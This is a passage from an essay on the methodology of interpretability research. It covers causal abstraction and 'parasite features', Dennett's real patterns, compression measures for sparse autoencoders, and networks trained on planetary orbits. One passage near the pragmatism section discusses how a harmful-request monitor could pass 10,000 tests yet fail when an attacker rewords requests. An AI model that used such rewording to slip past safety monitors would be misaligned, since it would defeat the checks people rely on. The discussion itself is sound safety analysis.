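*Parasite Features* proves that such an invertible linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to their spread. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described is a special case in which a patch works through a normally inactive pathway. In a parasite feature, the direction that controls the output can be one that the network uses all the time.

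The effect also occurs in trained networks. Sutter, Yao and their co-authors used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, with an extra linear step on two coordinates. In the language network Pythia-1b, they found a feature through which a subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. This finding is unlikely to mislead anyone, because no researcher would propose it as a theory of English grammar.

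Their second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from 7 + 4 to the tens column. The language model Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, and earlier researchers had suggested that it might also have a "carry" variable. Rotations had failed to find one, but the new maps succeeded. Copying the supposed variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 changed the model's answer from 91 to 81, as the carrying algorithm predicts.

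To test whether the network used this variable, the researchers deleted the two directions the map used. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. If the network needed those two directions to carry, its accuracy should have fallen much further. The test is good evidence that the network did not use the carry variable, but it is not conclusive, because other components may have made up for the loss.

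They also moved activations within the two-dimensional plane and recorded the output at each point. For the carry and gender features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For the feature that makes verbs agree with singular or plural subjects, which the network plausibly does use, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. Limiting the map helps, but a high score still needs support from checks like these.

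*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) starts from an abstraction that already holds and characterises the changes of description that are guaranteed to preserve it. This is useful once a researcher has the right abstraction, but it does not help them choose one.

### Simplicity and natural relations

Preferring simple or sparse explanations did not single one out in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and his co-authors doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. A simple algorithm can also require an enormous map to connect it to the network, and nobody has a principled way to weigh the map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers had the same difficulty with powerful probes.

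Measures based on information do not solve the problem that too many structures match. According to *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), they describe what information is present and how it is organised, but not how the system causally transforms it.

Comparing how simple a map each network needs is more useful than setting a rule for how simple a map must be. If a trained network matches an algorithm under a rotation, but a random network needs an eight-layer map, training has evidently made the algorithm's variable easier to recover. This doesn't single out one algorithm, because training could make the variables of several algorithms easier to recover at once.

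Newman's objection suggests allowing only natural relations, meaning those that play a role in how the system itself works. Geiger and colleagues consider this restriction and point out that it needs justification from outside the theory of intervention, since an unnatural map can give perfect control. In a network, researchers have at least a partial substitute for a philosophical theory of naturalness, which is to test whether the direction that carries a variable is also the one that later layers use. The carry feature failed that test. But a network can have several sets of variables that pass it, much as a plane has many pairs of axes.

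### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They say a network does, in a minimal sense, carry out every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map gives a researcher real control over the output. But they say not every such claim is a good explanation, and they think a good explanation should help predict what the network will do in new situations.

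They describe an odd device that solves the same-or-different puzzle. It works out $S$, whether the shapes match, and then the final answer $D$ directly from all four inputs, without ever working out $F$, whether the faces match. Yet $F$ can be recovered from $S$ and $D$, because $F=1$ exactly when $S=D$. For example, if the shapes match and the answer is "no", the faces must differ. One can even "set" $F$ to 1 by rewiring the device so that $D$ copies $S$. In the minimal sense, then, the device carries out the ordinary algorithm.

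The two systems behave differently when arrows replace the faces. A system that compares the second pair only needs to recognise the arrows to succeed. If the odd device gets $D$ from a table of shapes and faces, it fails, because the table has no entry for arrows. If we had taken the device to represent whether the faces match, we would have expected it to succeed.

There is some evidence that this criterion works on real networks. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Jing Huang and others, who located causal variables with linear maps and used them to predict how language networks would do on altered versions of a task. In one task, the network had to judge whether a price was between two numbers, and the altered versions changed the currency, for example from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The variables helped to predict behaviour in cases where other methods could fail.

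Sutter and colleagues' results also support it. The complex map did well on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low when the names had not occurred in its training, so it matters how different the new cases are. The parasite features also passed tests on examples held back from training. Deleting the carry feature's directions exposed it, but a new set of sums drawn in the same way would not have.

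Geiger and colleagues also argue that the arbitrary maps are hard to find, and mention that even multilayered reversible networks could not learn them. That matches the results for an algorithm that first copies one of the four inputs and then calculates the answer in a single step, where accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. But researchers did learn maps that worked on random networks for the algorithm that compares both pairs and for the names task.

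Predicting new cases is still the best of these remedies, because it tests the explanation on cases the map could not have been fitted to in training. But two algorithms can make the same predictions on every new case anyone tries, so explanations of networks face the same problem of unconceived alternatives as theories about planets.

### Living with several explanations

Another response is to stop requiring a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Having several good explanations may not be a problem for someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

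A realist can still accept whatever all the surviving explanations have in common. If every perfect circuit in a network contained a particular neuron, a researcher could reasonably conclude that the neuron matters without knowing which logical operation it performs. This is close to Worrall's position on light, but Newman's objection doesn't apply because the claim is about a specific neuron and what happens without it.

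Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm, without trying to identify it. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task, then compare the activations of all the variants. If the two networks share an algorithm, each should be no more similar to its own variants than to the other's. The score is 1 when the comparison cannot separate the two groups of variants and 0 when it always can.

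They first tried the method on networks they had built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the networks' algorithms sorted the list, and two counted its entries. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores, while the average was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs in which one sorted and the other counted. On the task of choosing the right name, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia networks was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

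The method avoids having to choose one description, but part of the problem remains. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language networks by changing the components outside a known circuit. If a network has many valid circuits, the choice of circuit determines which changes count as harmless, and that could affect the score.

### Unstated assumptions

All of these remedies add assumptions, such as that variables are linear or that a patch acts through only one pathway. A causal claim is only as well supported as the assumptions that rule out competing claims. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026) examined whether researchers state these assumptions.

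They chose ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction, patching and probes. None had a section that set out its identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them explicitly. Five papers supported a causal claim with a good score on some measure, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduced the network's output, without separately arguing that the score could single out a cause. Three more did this to some extent. The other two, both studies of how such methods fail, treated the score and the causal claim as separate questions.

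The audit is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and only one person classified them. Requiring a dedicated section is also a strict test, since a paper can state its assumptions elsewhere. In their follow-up, two coders classified 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated sections, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. A paper that doesn't mention its assumptions in the abstract may still state them in the main text. The coders also disagreed often about what counted as partial disclosure. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an argument about identification, depending on how the disagreements are settled.

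Their recommendation, which does not depend on these counts, is that researchers say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, give evidence or a possible test for each, and explain what would change if one were false. For the carry variable in Llama, one assumption would be that the network adjusts the tens digit using the same direction that separates sums with a carry from those without one. Readers would then know that agreement under swaps could not by itself establish this assumption.

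## Reality as useful compression

Physicists keep two formulations of mechanics because both describe the same motions correctly, and two explanations of a network might both be right in a similar way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of what makes a pattern real, in *Real Patterns* (1991), allows for this. Dennett was asking whether people really have beliefs. Beliefs and desires let us predict one another very well, but nobody has found a belief in a brain the way a surgeon finds a blood vessel.

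Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a piece of the object, yet physicists take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. His "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. He used compression to separate real patterns from mere appearances. On his account, a pattern is real if it makes possible a description of the data that is shorter than a full listing, even if nobody has found that description yet.

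### Stripes and gliders

His simplest example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer. If a faulty printer changes nine dots, the sender can add a list of exceptions, at about 10 bits each. If it changes 225 dots, that list would take 2,250 bits, but a more efficient code for the exceptions takes only about 730, so describing the stripes still saves some bits. If it changes half the dots at random, describing the stripes saves nothing.

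Dennett's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise, it will be off. A *glider* is a group of five "on" cells that returns to the same shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

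Suppose someone films a glider for 200 steps on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Recording every cell at every step takes 2 million bits, and recording only the positions of the "on" cells takes 14,000. Recording where the glider starts and which way it is heading takes about 18 bits, plus roughly 40 to explain what a glider is. If the screen shows three wrong dots during the film, listing when and where they appear takes another 66 bits, for a total of less than 130.

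However, Conway's rule fits in 18 bits and the five starting cells in 70, and together they also reproduce the film without its faults. The glider's main advantage over the rule is that it saves work. With the rule, finding the glider at step 200 can take 2 million cell updates, whereas someone who knows about gliders divides 200 by 4 and moves it 50 cells. Dennett relies on savings in both bits and work. A large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer that plays chess, and anyone who realised this could predict its next move by looking for a good one instead of updating trillions of cells.

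### The two-part formula

Statisticians use a general version of this accounting, which Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, applies to Dennett's idea. The total description length of data $D$ under a pattern or model $M$ is

$$L(M)+L(D\mid M),$$

the length of the pattern plus the length of whatever someone who knows the pattern still needs in order to recover the data. His example is the string 0110111001101110. To keep the sums easy, he counts each wrong digit as one bit and the instruction to repeat as free.

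| Pattern | Length of pattern | Wrong digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Give the whole string | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The second pattern is the best of the three, but "repeat 01101110 twice" is better still, giving the string exactly for a total of 8. The formula can rank only the patterns that someone proposes, and no general procedure finds the shortest description of every string. A researcher can therefore show that a pattern is real by producing a short description, but usually cannot show that no better one exists.

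### Degrees, rivals and missing parts

If being real means shortening a description, some things can be more real than others. Describing the dots as stripes shortens the description by nearly its full length when nine dots are wrong, and by about a fifth when 225 are.

The same data can also contain two real patterns. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and expects many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated pattern and expects few. Both get rich this way. Jones and Brown might also each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Even if the two accounts predict equally well over the years, one may predict that she will kill herself and the other that she won't. Dennett holds that the outcome need not show which account gave her real beliefs, because each was bound to fail sometimes.

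Finally, a real pattern need not be a separate part of anything. After a few steps, a glider shares no cells with its earlier self. A clear pattern also need not come from an equally clear process. Dennett made similar stripes by scattering dots around five centres and then repeatedly recolouring small windows of the picture to match the majority colour in each, with no step that printed ten black dots and then ten white. He still thinks such patterns have causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what readers take it to mean predicts this better than the colour of its letters does.

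### Patterns nobody can do without

Dennett's standard admits many redundant patterns. In a 2007 book, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross added that a real pattern must support predictions about unobserved cases, and that no more economical pattern should make it superfluous. *Real patterns and indispensability*, by Suñé and Martínez, shows that this definition still admits superfluous patterns. The paper writes $K(D)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $D$, and $K(D\mid P)$ for that length when the program can also read $P$. In its simplified version of Ladyman and Ross's definition, $P$ is real if it carries information about some data $D$ and nothing simpler than $P$ can reconstruct all of $D$.

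Now take three random strings of 200 megabytes each, join them, and let $D$ be two copies of the result. The first string is a real pattern in $D$, since it occurs twice. But so, by the definition, is that string with 200 megabytes of unrelated noise attached. The padded string still carries information about $D$, and nothing under 600 megabytes can reconstruct all of $D$. Suñé and Martínez instead call a pattern $Q$ dispensable if there is a simpler pattern $P$ for which

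$$K(D\mid P,Q)=K(D\mid P),$$

so that $Q$ adds nothing to what $P$ already provides. This excludes the padded string. They admit that anyone can make a random string count as real by inventing data that contains it twice, so the data has to come from actual research.

One objection is that the length of a description depends on the language used. In a private code, the single letter F could stand for an entire picture. Dennett answers that a general code needs a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and those names would be as long as the pictures. Suñé and Martínez add that changing the programming language changes the shortest length by at most a constant, whatever the data. This reply works for large amounts of data. If translating between two languages takes 1,000 bits, the choice of language hardly matters for a film of 2 million bits, but it could cancel the whole saving from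 compressing a picture of 900 bits. It could also reverse the ranking of two patterns whose descriptions differ in length by 50 bits.

### Is this instrumentalism under another name?

Dennett declined to say whether his view was a sort of realism or instrumentalism. Ladyman and Ross call themselves instrumentalists about individual objects, including chairs and electrons, but realists about what science describes. The account differs from plain instrumentalism because people's purposes determine only which real patterns are worth using, not whether a shorter description exists.

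*Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister 2026) argues that if any pattern is real, all of them are. Any data set can be written as any pattern plus a remainder. For example, the measurements 5, 7, 6 are the pattern 1, 2, 3 plus 4, 5, 3, but they are also 9, 0, 9 plus −4, 7, −3. Since the world causes all of the data, McAllister thinks every component is evidence of something in the world. He rejects compression as a test of whether a pattern is real because how well a pattern compresses the data depends on the noise. A pattern with a genuine cause may give the shortest description in one experiment, but a different pattern may give a shorter one when other causes change. He also considers it arbitrary to count a pattern as predictive only if its errors stay below some level.

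But it is not arbitrary to require that a pattern shorten the description of the data. The pattern 9, 0, 9 leaves a remainder that takes at least as long to describe as the measurements themselves, so it does not count as real by Dennett's standard. A pattern hidden by noise in one experiment can still meet that standard in another. McAllister is right that compressing one set of data does not identify a cause.

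Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, answers that problem better than compression alone does. He considers the Game of Life a misleading example because gliders show up in only one kind of data, whereas temperature shows up in many. He thinks belief in a scientific object should depend on whether different kinds of measurement agree, as they did for Perrin's molecules. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, likewise thinks real patterns only partly explain how physics can describe the same matter as particles and as a continuous substance, and he uses structural realism to explain the rest.

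### The strong feature hypothesis

Some research on networks has relied on a more demanding idea of what is real, called the *strong feature hypothesis*. It holds that everything a network computes with is a direction in its activations, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. A large enough catalogue of directions would then describe the whole computation. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against the hypothesis in 2024. Smith accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but not that they represent everything this way.

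Smith argues that a larger dictionary can be worse than a smaller one. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, six directions describe it, but a larger dictionary may list all nine combinations. In the extreme it has one entry per input, which is as little use as a number system that gives every number its own unrelated name. Smith also argues that some variables serve a purpose within a computation without matching anything in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but nobody could work out the counter's purpose from the inputs that activate it.

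Smith's most important argument uses another of Dennett's ideas, *tacit* representation. A chess program may prefer one move because it searched 200 moves ahead and that move came out better on average. The preference is real and predictable, but the reason for it may not be written down anywhere in the program. Bacteria behave as if they were trying to leave descendants, but nothing inside them explicitly represents that goal. If a network pursued a goal in this way, searching a complete catalogue of its features for dangerous ones would not reveal it.

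This shows how the hypothesis could fail but doesn't show that it does. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language network. Smith later wished the essay had been written more confidently, partly because of a regress. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands it.

### Measuring dictionaries in bits

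Description length gives researchers a way to decide when a dictionary has become too large. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. For each token, the sender names the active directions and gives their strengths. With $L_0$ active directions out of $D$, and $B$ bits for each strength, this takes at most about

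$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits. An SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active directions out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers in the activation. The receiver also needs the dictionary. At 7 bits per number that is about 134 million bits, which the savings repay after some 34,000 tokens. The comparison flatters the SAE, whose reconstruction misses 7% of the variance. By Dennett's standard it has still found a real pattern in the activations, though not necessarily one that the network uses.

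The measure also helps with feature splitting. Suppose two features each occur on 10% of tokens, independently. Recording which of them are present takes 0.94 bits per token. Adding a third direction for the combination lowers the average number of active directions from 0.20 to 0.19, so a training method that rewards only sparsity would add it. But it also lengthens the description slightly, to 0.95 bits. If the two features occurred together on 8% of tokens, the extra direction would be worth adding because it would shorten the description to 0.69 bits. On images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with equal reconstruction errors. The SAE with the shortest description used directions that looked like pen strokes. Larger dictionaries tended to contain whole digits, and smaller ones contained fragments.

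More recent work suggests that ordinary training often misses the short description. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but in every setting they matched fewer than 4% of the true features on average and used around ten times as many active directions as the data required. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces splitting to the training objective. Two features stay separate only if each can still take its usual values when the other is off. "Dog" and "greyhound" fail this condition because "greyhound" can't be active when "dog" is off.

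Other researchers apply the idea to a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour on each input, averaged over the training data. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and each input should need as few of them as possible. For example, if a network computes $2x_1+3x_2$, its weights $(2,3)$ split into $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$, and an input with $x_2=0$ needs only the first. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses a different method to look for components with the same properties.

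*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds a stricter causal requirement. If three components out of a hundred are said to matter for some input, the network must give the same output with those three alone and with any selection of the other 97 added. Classifying two components as unimportant because they cancel each other out would fail this test, since removing just one of them changes the output. A compressed description that passes is much closer to a claim about mechanism, but the approach still assumes that the network is organised economically, which training does not guarantee.

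### Explanations that only have to work

Pragmatists about interpretability doubt that researchers need the true mechanism. In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues describe much of the field as a search for the one true algorithm, and side instead with those who want useful models. They treat an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, used to answer a stated range of questions about what would happen if something changed. A good explanation lets people predict and control the network, keeps working under new interventions and is robust to noise. Like constructive empiricists, they require less than truth, but they still want researchers to test each explanation against serious rivals and report how uncertain it is. Smith has moved in a similar direction, and now sees SAEs as tools for exploring and debugging networks rather than for finding their true variables.

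For many purposes, a useful compression is enough. A company that steers a chatbot towards politeness can read its replies every day and adjust the steering when it stops working. Engineers likewise use Newton's mechanics, though they know Einstein's is more accurate.

A high success rate is not always enough to justify relying on an explanation. Suppose a monitor for harmful requests makes no mistakes in 10,000 randomly chosen tests. Its users can be 95% confident that it fails less than 3 times in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 failures a day if it handles a million requests. That figure applies only to requests like the ones in the tests. Méloux and colleagues themselves point out that explanations which fit equally well can diverge without limit on new data. For example, a network might refuse harmful requests because it recognises their purpose or their usual wording. Both explanations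 could pass all 10,000 tests but make opposite predictions about what happens when an attacker rewords the request.

A pragmatist can reply that this is a demand for better generalisation, and that researchers can meet it by testing reworded requests. That works if someone thinks of the rewording, but it doesn't help with situations that nobody can safely rehearse, such as a network gaining control of equipment it has never operated. A claim about mechanism can at least suggest which changes in circumstances would matter, and researchers can test parts of it in advance by intervening inside the network. For instance, the edits to Othello-GPT produced the right moves on boards that no legal game could reach.

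Dennett's bettors choose between a simple pattern and an accurate one partly by how dangerous errors are. Likewise, when a mistake would be harmful and feedback would come too late, a user needs to know enough of the true mechanism to rule out explanations that make different predictions in the cases that matter. Someone responsible for Ella's safety could not dismiss a wrong prediction about her life as noise, as Brown could with a wrong prediction about what she would order for dinner.

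## From what is in the network to what is in the world

A feature can be stable, belong to the network and match its label without corresponding to anything outside the network. This matters most when scientists train a network on data from nature and then look inside it for discoveries.

Scientists use the word "feature" for three things. A *parametric feature* is something in the network's numbers, such as a weight or a direction. A *diagnostic feature* is a pattern in the input that the network responds to, and a *real-world feature* is a property of the thing under study. Suppose a network recognises cats, and one of its directions becomes active on image patches that show an ear. The direction is a parametric feature, the patch is a diagnostic feature, and the ear on the cat is a real-world feature. The patch may include background pixels that the network depends on but that are not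 part of the cat.

Many different features of the first two kinds can serve the same task. Suppose a network predicts a tree's age by adding $w_1$ times its height to $w_2$ times its width, both on suitable scales, and that height and width are equal for every tree in the data. The weights $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(3,-2)$ then fit equally well. With the first pair, only height affects the prediction. With the second, only width does. With the third, the network predicts a lower age for the wider of two trees of the same height. For a new tree with height 2 and width 5, the three pairs predict ages of 2, 5 and −4.

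Large networks have far more room for such alternatives, and researchers have several methods of interpreting them. In cosmology, two of these methods disagreed about whether networks relied on the peaks or the voids in the data. Researchers hoping for a discovery cannot settle such a disagreement by picking the interpretation that matches a known answer. One reasonable response is to treat a feature found in a network as a tool rather than as evidence by itself. The feature can still suggest a prediction about the world, and the result of testing that prediction is evidence.

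### Can a network represent its subject?

An engineer who tests a scale model of a bridge draws conclusions about the bridge. Philosophers call this *surrogative inference*. Kieval asks whether deep networks allow it in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*. On *substantive* views, a model represents its target because of a real relation between them, such as similarity, and its users have to say which part of the model stands for which part of the target. Scientists who use a network for prediction usually skip this step and read off the output. Kieval concludes that such networks don't represent their targets in the substantive sense.

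*Deflationary* views require only a practice that justifies the inferences. Networks might then count as representations, but if any successful inference from one thing to another is enough, the word "representation" means very little. Kieval's solution is to look at how scientists design a network. AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has components designed around the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Building in such knowledge gives scientists some reason to expect that the network will learn real structure, even if they cannot say what its parts stand for. They have less reason to expect this of a general-purpose network.

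Kieval doubts that probes and patching can fill the gap, because they explain the network and not its subject. But a well-tested label does assign a part of the network to a part of its subject, which is the step Kieval says is missing. Researchers still need evidence that the assignment holds outside the network. Sullivan (2022) argues that the main limit on how well scientists can understand the world through networks is the lack of such evidence, not the networks' complexity.

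The no-miracles argument is a quicker way to get from the network to the world. It suggests that if a network's predictions are extremely accurate, the network must have captured something about how its subject works. Planetary motion is a good test of this argument because physicists know the correct laws.

### A network trained on planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

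$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that can predict orbits has made the same advance.

They simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. To find out whether it relied on Newtonian quantities, they used what they call an *inductive bias probe*, which tests how a network generalises from a few examples:

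1. Choose a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine how an orbit continues.
2. Fine-tune the network on a small set of examples of that function.
3. Record its answers for other orbits.
4. Repeat this for 100 functions, and compare the pattern of answers with that of a reference model that receives the masses, positions and velocities directly.

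A network that relied on these quantities would give related answers for orbits in similar states. This network's answers were often similar for very different states and different for nearly identical ones.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned

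$$F\propto\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}.$$

For another sample, the search returned $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, but this formula does not contain the distance. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. When the researchers applied the same search to the reference model, it found the correct law every time, so the search method did not cause the failure.

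The experiment is a clear counterexample to the short cut, since the network predicted almost perfectly but did not apply Newton's law to a new task. It is weaker evidence about what was inside the network before fine-tuning. Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, so the strange formulas summarise bad predictions and need not describe anything the network computes. Fine-tuning changes the network, and could have damaged what the researchers were looking for.

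Their results for Othello are similar. They fine-tuned networks on simple functions of the board and checked how often two games that had led to the same board received the same answer. A transformer, the usual type of language network, scored 0.703 if it had first learned to predict Othello moves and 0.708 if it had not. When they fine-tuned a network to report the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board often allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. These results are compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT, which tested only whether the board directions control the network's moves, because a network can keep track of the board to predict moves without using it for other tasks.

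### Did the test erase the physics?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment without changing the network. They trained a linear probe to read the force from the network's activations, then tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits with unfamiliar settings, such as different star masses. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so some of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's processing. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force.

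They traced the damage to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. As the network adapted to these examples, its later layers lost information about the planet's speed and distance. Symbolic regression on the probe's readings produced a formula with a $1/r^2$ term, plus a remainder that depended on the distance and the star's mass. This formula is closer to Newton's law than the earlier ones, but in Newton's law the masses multiply $1/r^2$. The average error was still about 25%.

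Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network failed and explain why. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the embeddings of tokens for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this imperfectly, and the best linear prediction of the coordinates from its token embeddings explained 86% of their variance. This error matters because calculating a force requires an accurate distance.

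Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. They found that what these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions available | Variance explained for force | Variance explained for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
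| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

The network with a short memory encoded Newton's forces precisely in its activations, while the one with a long memory encoded Kepler's ellipses. The long-memory network made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. A scientist who chose between them by accuracy alone would have picked the network without a precise representation of force.

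The two replies' apparent disagreement about whether an ordinary network learns forces comes partly from different standards of success. Internò and colleagues count a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to at most 83% of the variance, as recovering the law, while Liu and colleagues regard 90% as only partial. Both replies rely on linear probes, so neither shows that the network uses the information about force.

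The short-memory result is also less surprising than it sounds. Over short time steps, a planet's next position along one axis is approximately

$$x_{t+1}\approx 2x_t-x_{t-1}+a,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration per step. If the last two positions were 10 and 12 and the acceleration is −0.5, the next position is 13.5. A network that sees only two positions can hardly predict the third without working out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The researchers did not tell the network that the force follows an inverse-square law, but by limiting its memory they made force the natural thing to compute. This supports Kieval's view that the design of a network can justify claims about its contents, although scientists exploring an unfamiliar subject may not know which limit to impose.

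The long-memory network also represented something real, since planets do move in ellipses and the shape of the ellipse is a feature of the orbit. It would be a mistake to infer from the network's success that it represented the cause of the motion. The difference would presumably matter if the network were used to predict the path of a planet orbiting two stars.

### Do different networks find the same world?

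Agreement between many networks may be better evidence about the world than the contents of one network. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They named it after Plato's theory that ordinary things are imperfect copies of ideal Forms. Part of their evidence was that the representations of networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text became more alike as the networks improved. Their proposed explanation is that pictures and text have a common cause. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence about one both come from the same world, so a good enough statistical model of pictures or of text should reflect that world's structure.

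Researchers cannot compare two networks' activations number by number, because the lists may differ in length and their entries have no shared meaning. They compare relations between inputs instead. For one common score, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), they give one network a set of pictures and record how similar the activations are for each pair of pictures. They do the same for the other network with the matching captions. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables of similarities, after an adjustment that subtracts averages, the score is

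$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the tables are identical up to scale. A second measure, *neighbour overlap*, uses only the closest inputs. If three of the ten pictures nearest to a given picture have captions among the ten nearest to that picture's caption, the overlap is 0.3.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher scores without being more alike. One reason is width, the number of values in each activation vector. In a space with many dimensions, random activations are nearly perpendicular, so each input resembles itself and little else, and the similarity tables of any two networks with such activations look much the same. With 1,024 inputs and activations made of 1,024 independent random numbers, the expected CKA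 between two unrelated networks is about 0.5. If the activations have 8,192 numbers instead, it is about 0.89. Chance neighbour overlap does not depend on width, and with ten neighbours it is only $10/1{,}023$, or about 1%.

The other reason is that deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each allow 1,600.

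Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects with a null test. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the whole result, including the choice of the best layers, and repeated this many times. If $\tau$ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and $s$ is the original score, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

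With $\tau=0.5$, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and a score of 0.45 becomes zero.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using 1,024 pictures with text. Before the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language network's ability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language networks matched the vision networks more closely in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs are. For example, points at 1, 2 and 4 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 1, 2 and 100.

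Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that matched completely would also share neighbours, though networks can share neighbours without matching completely. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank criteria for a match between networks from weak to strong. They conclude that the Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind of match, while its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest.

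### What could explain the agreement that remains?

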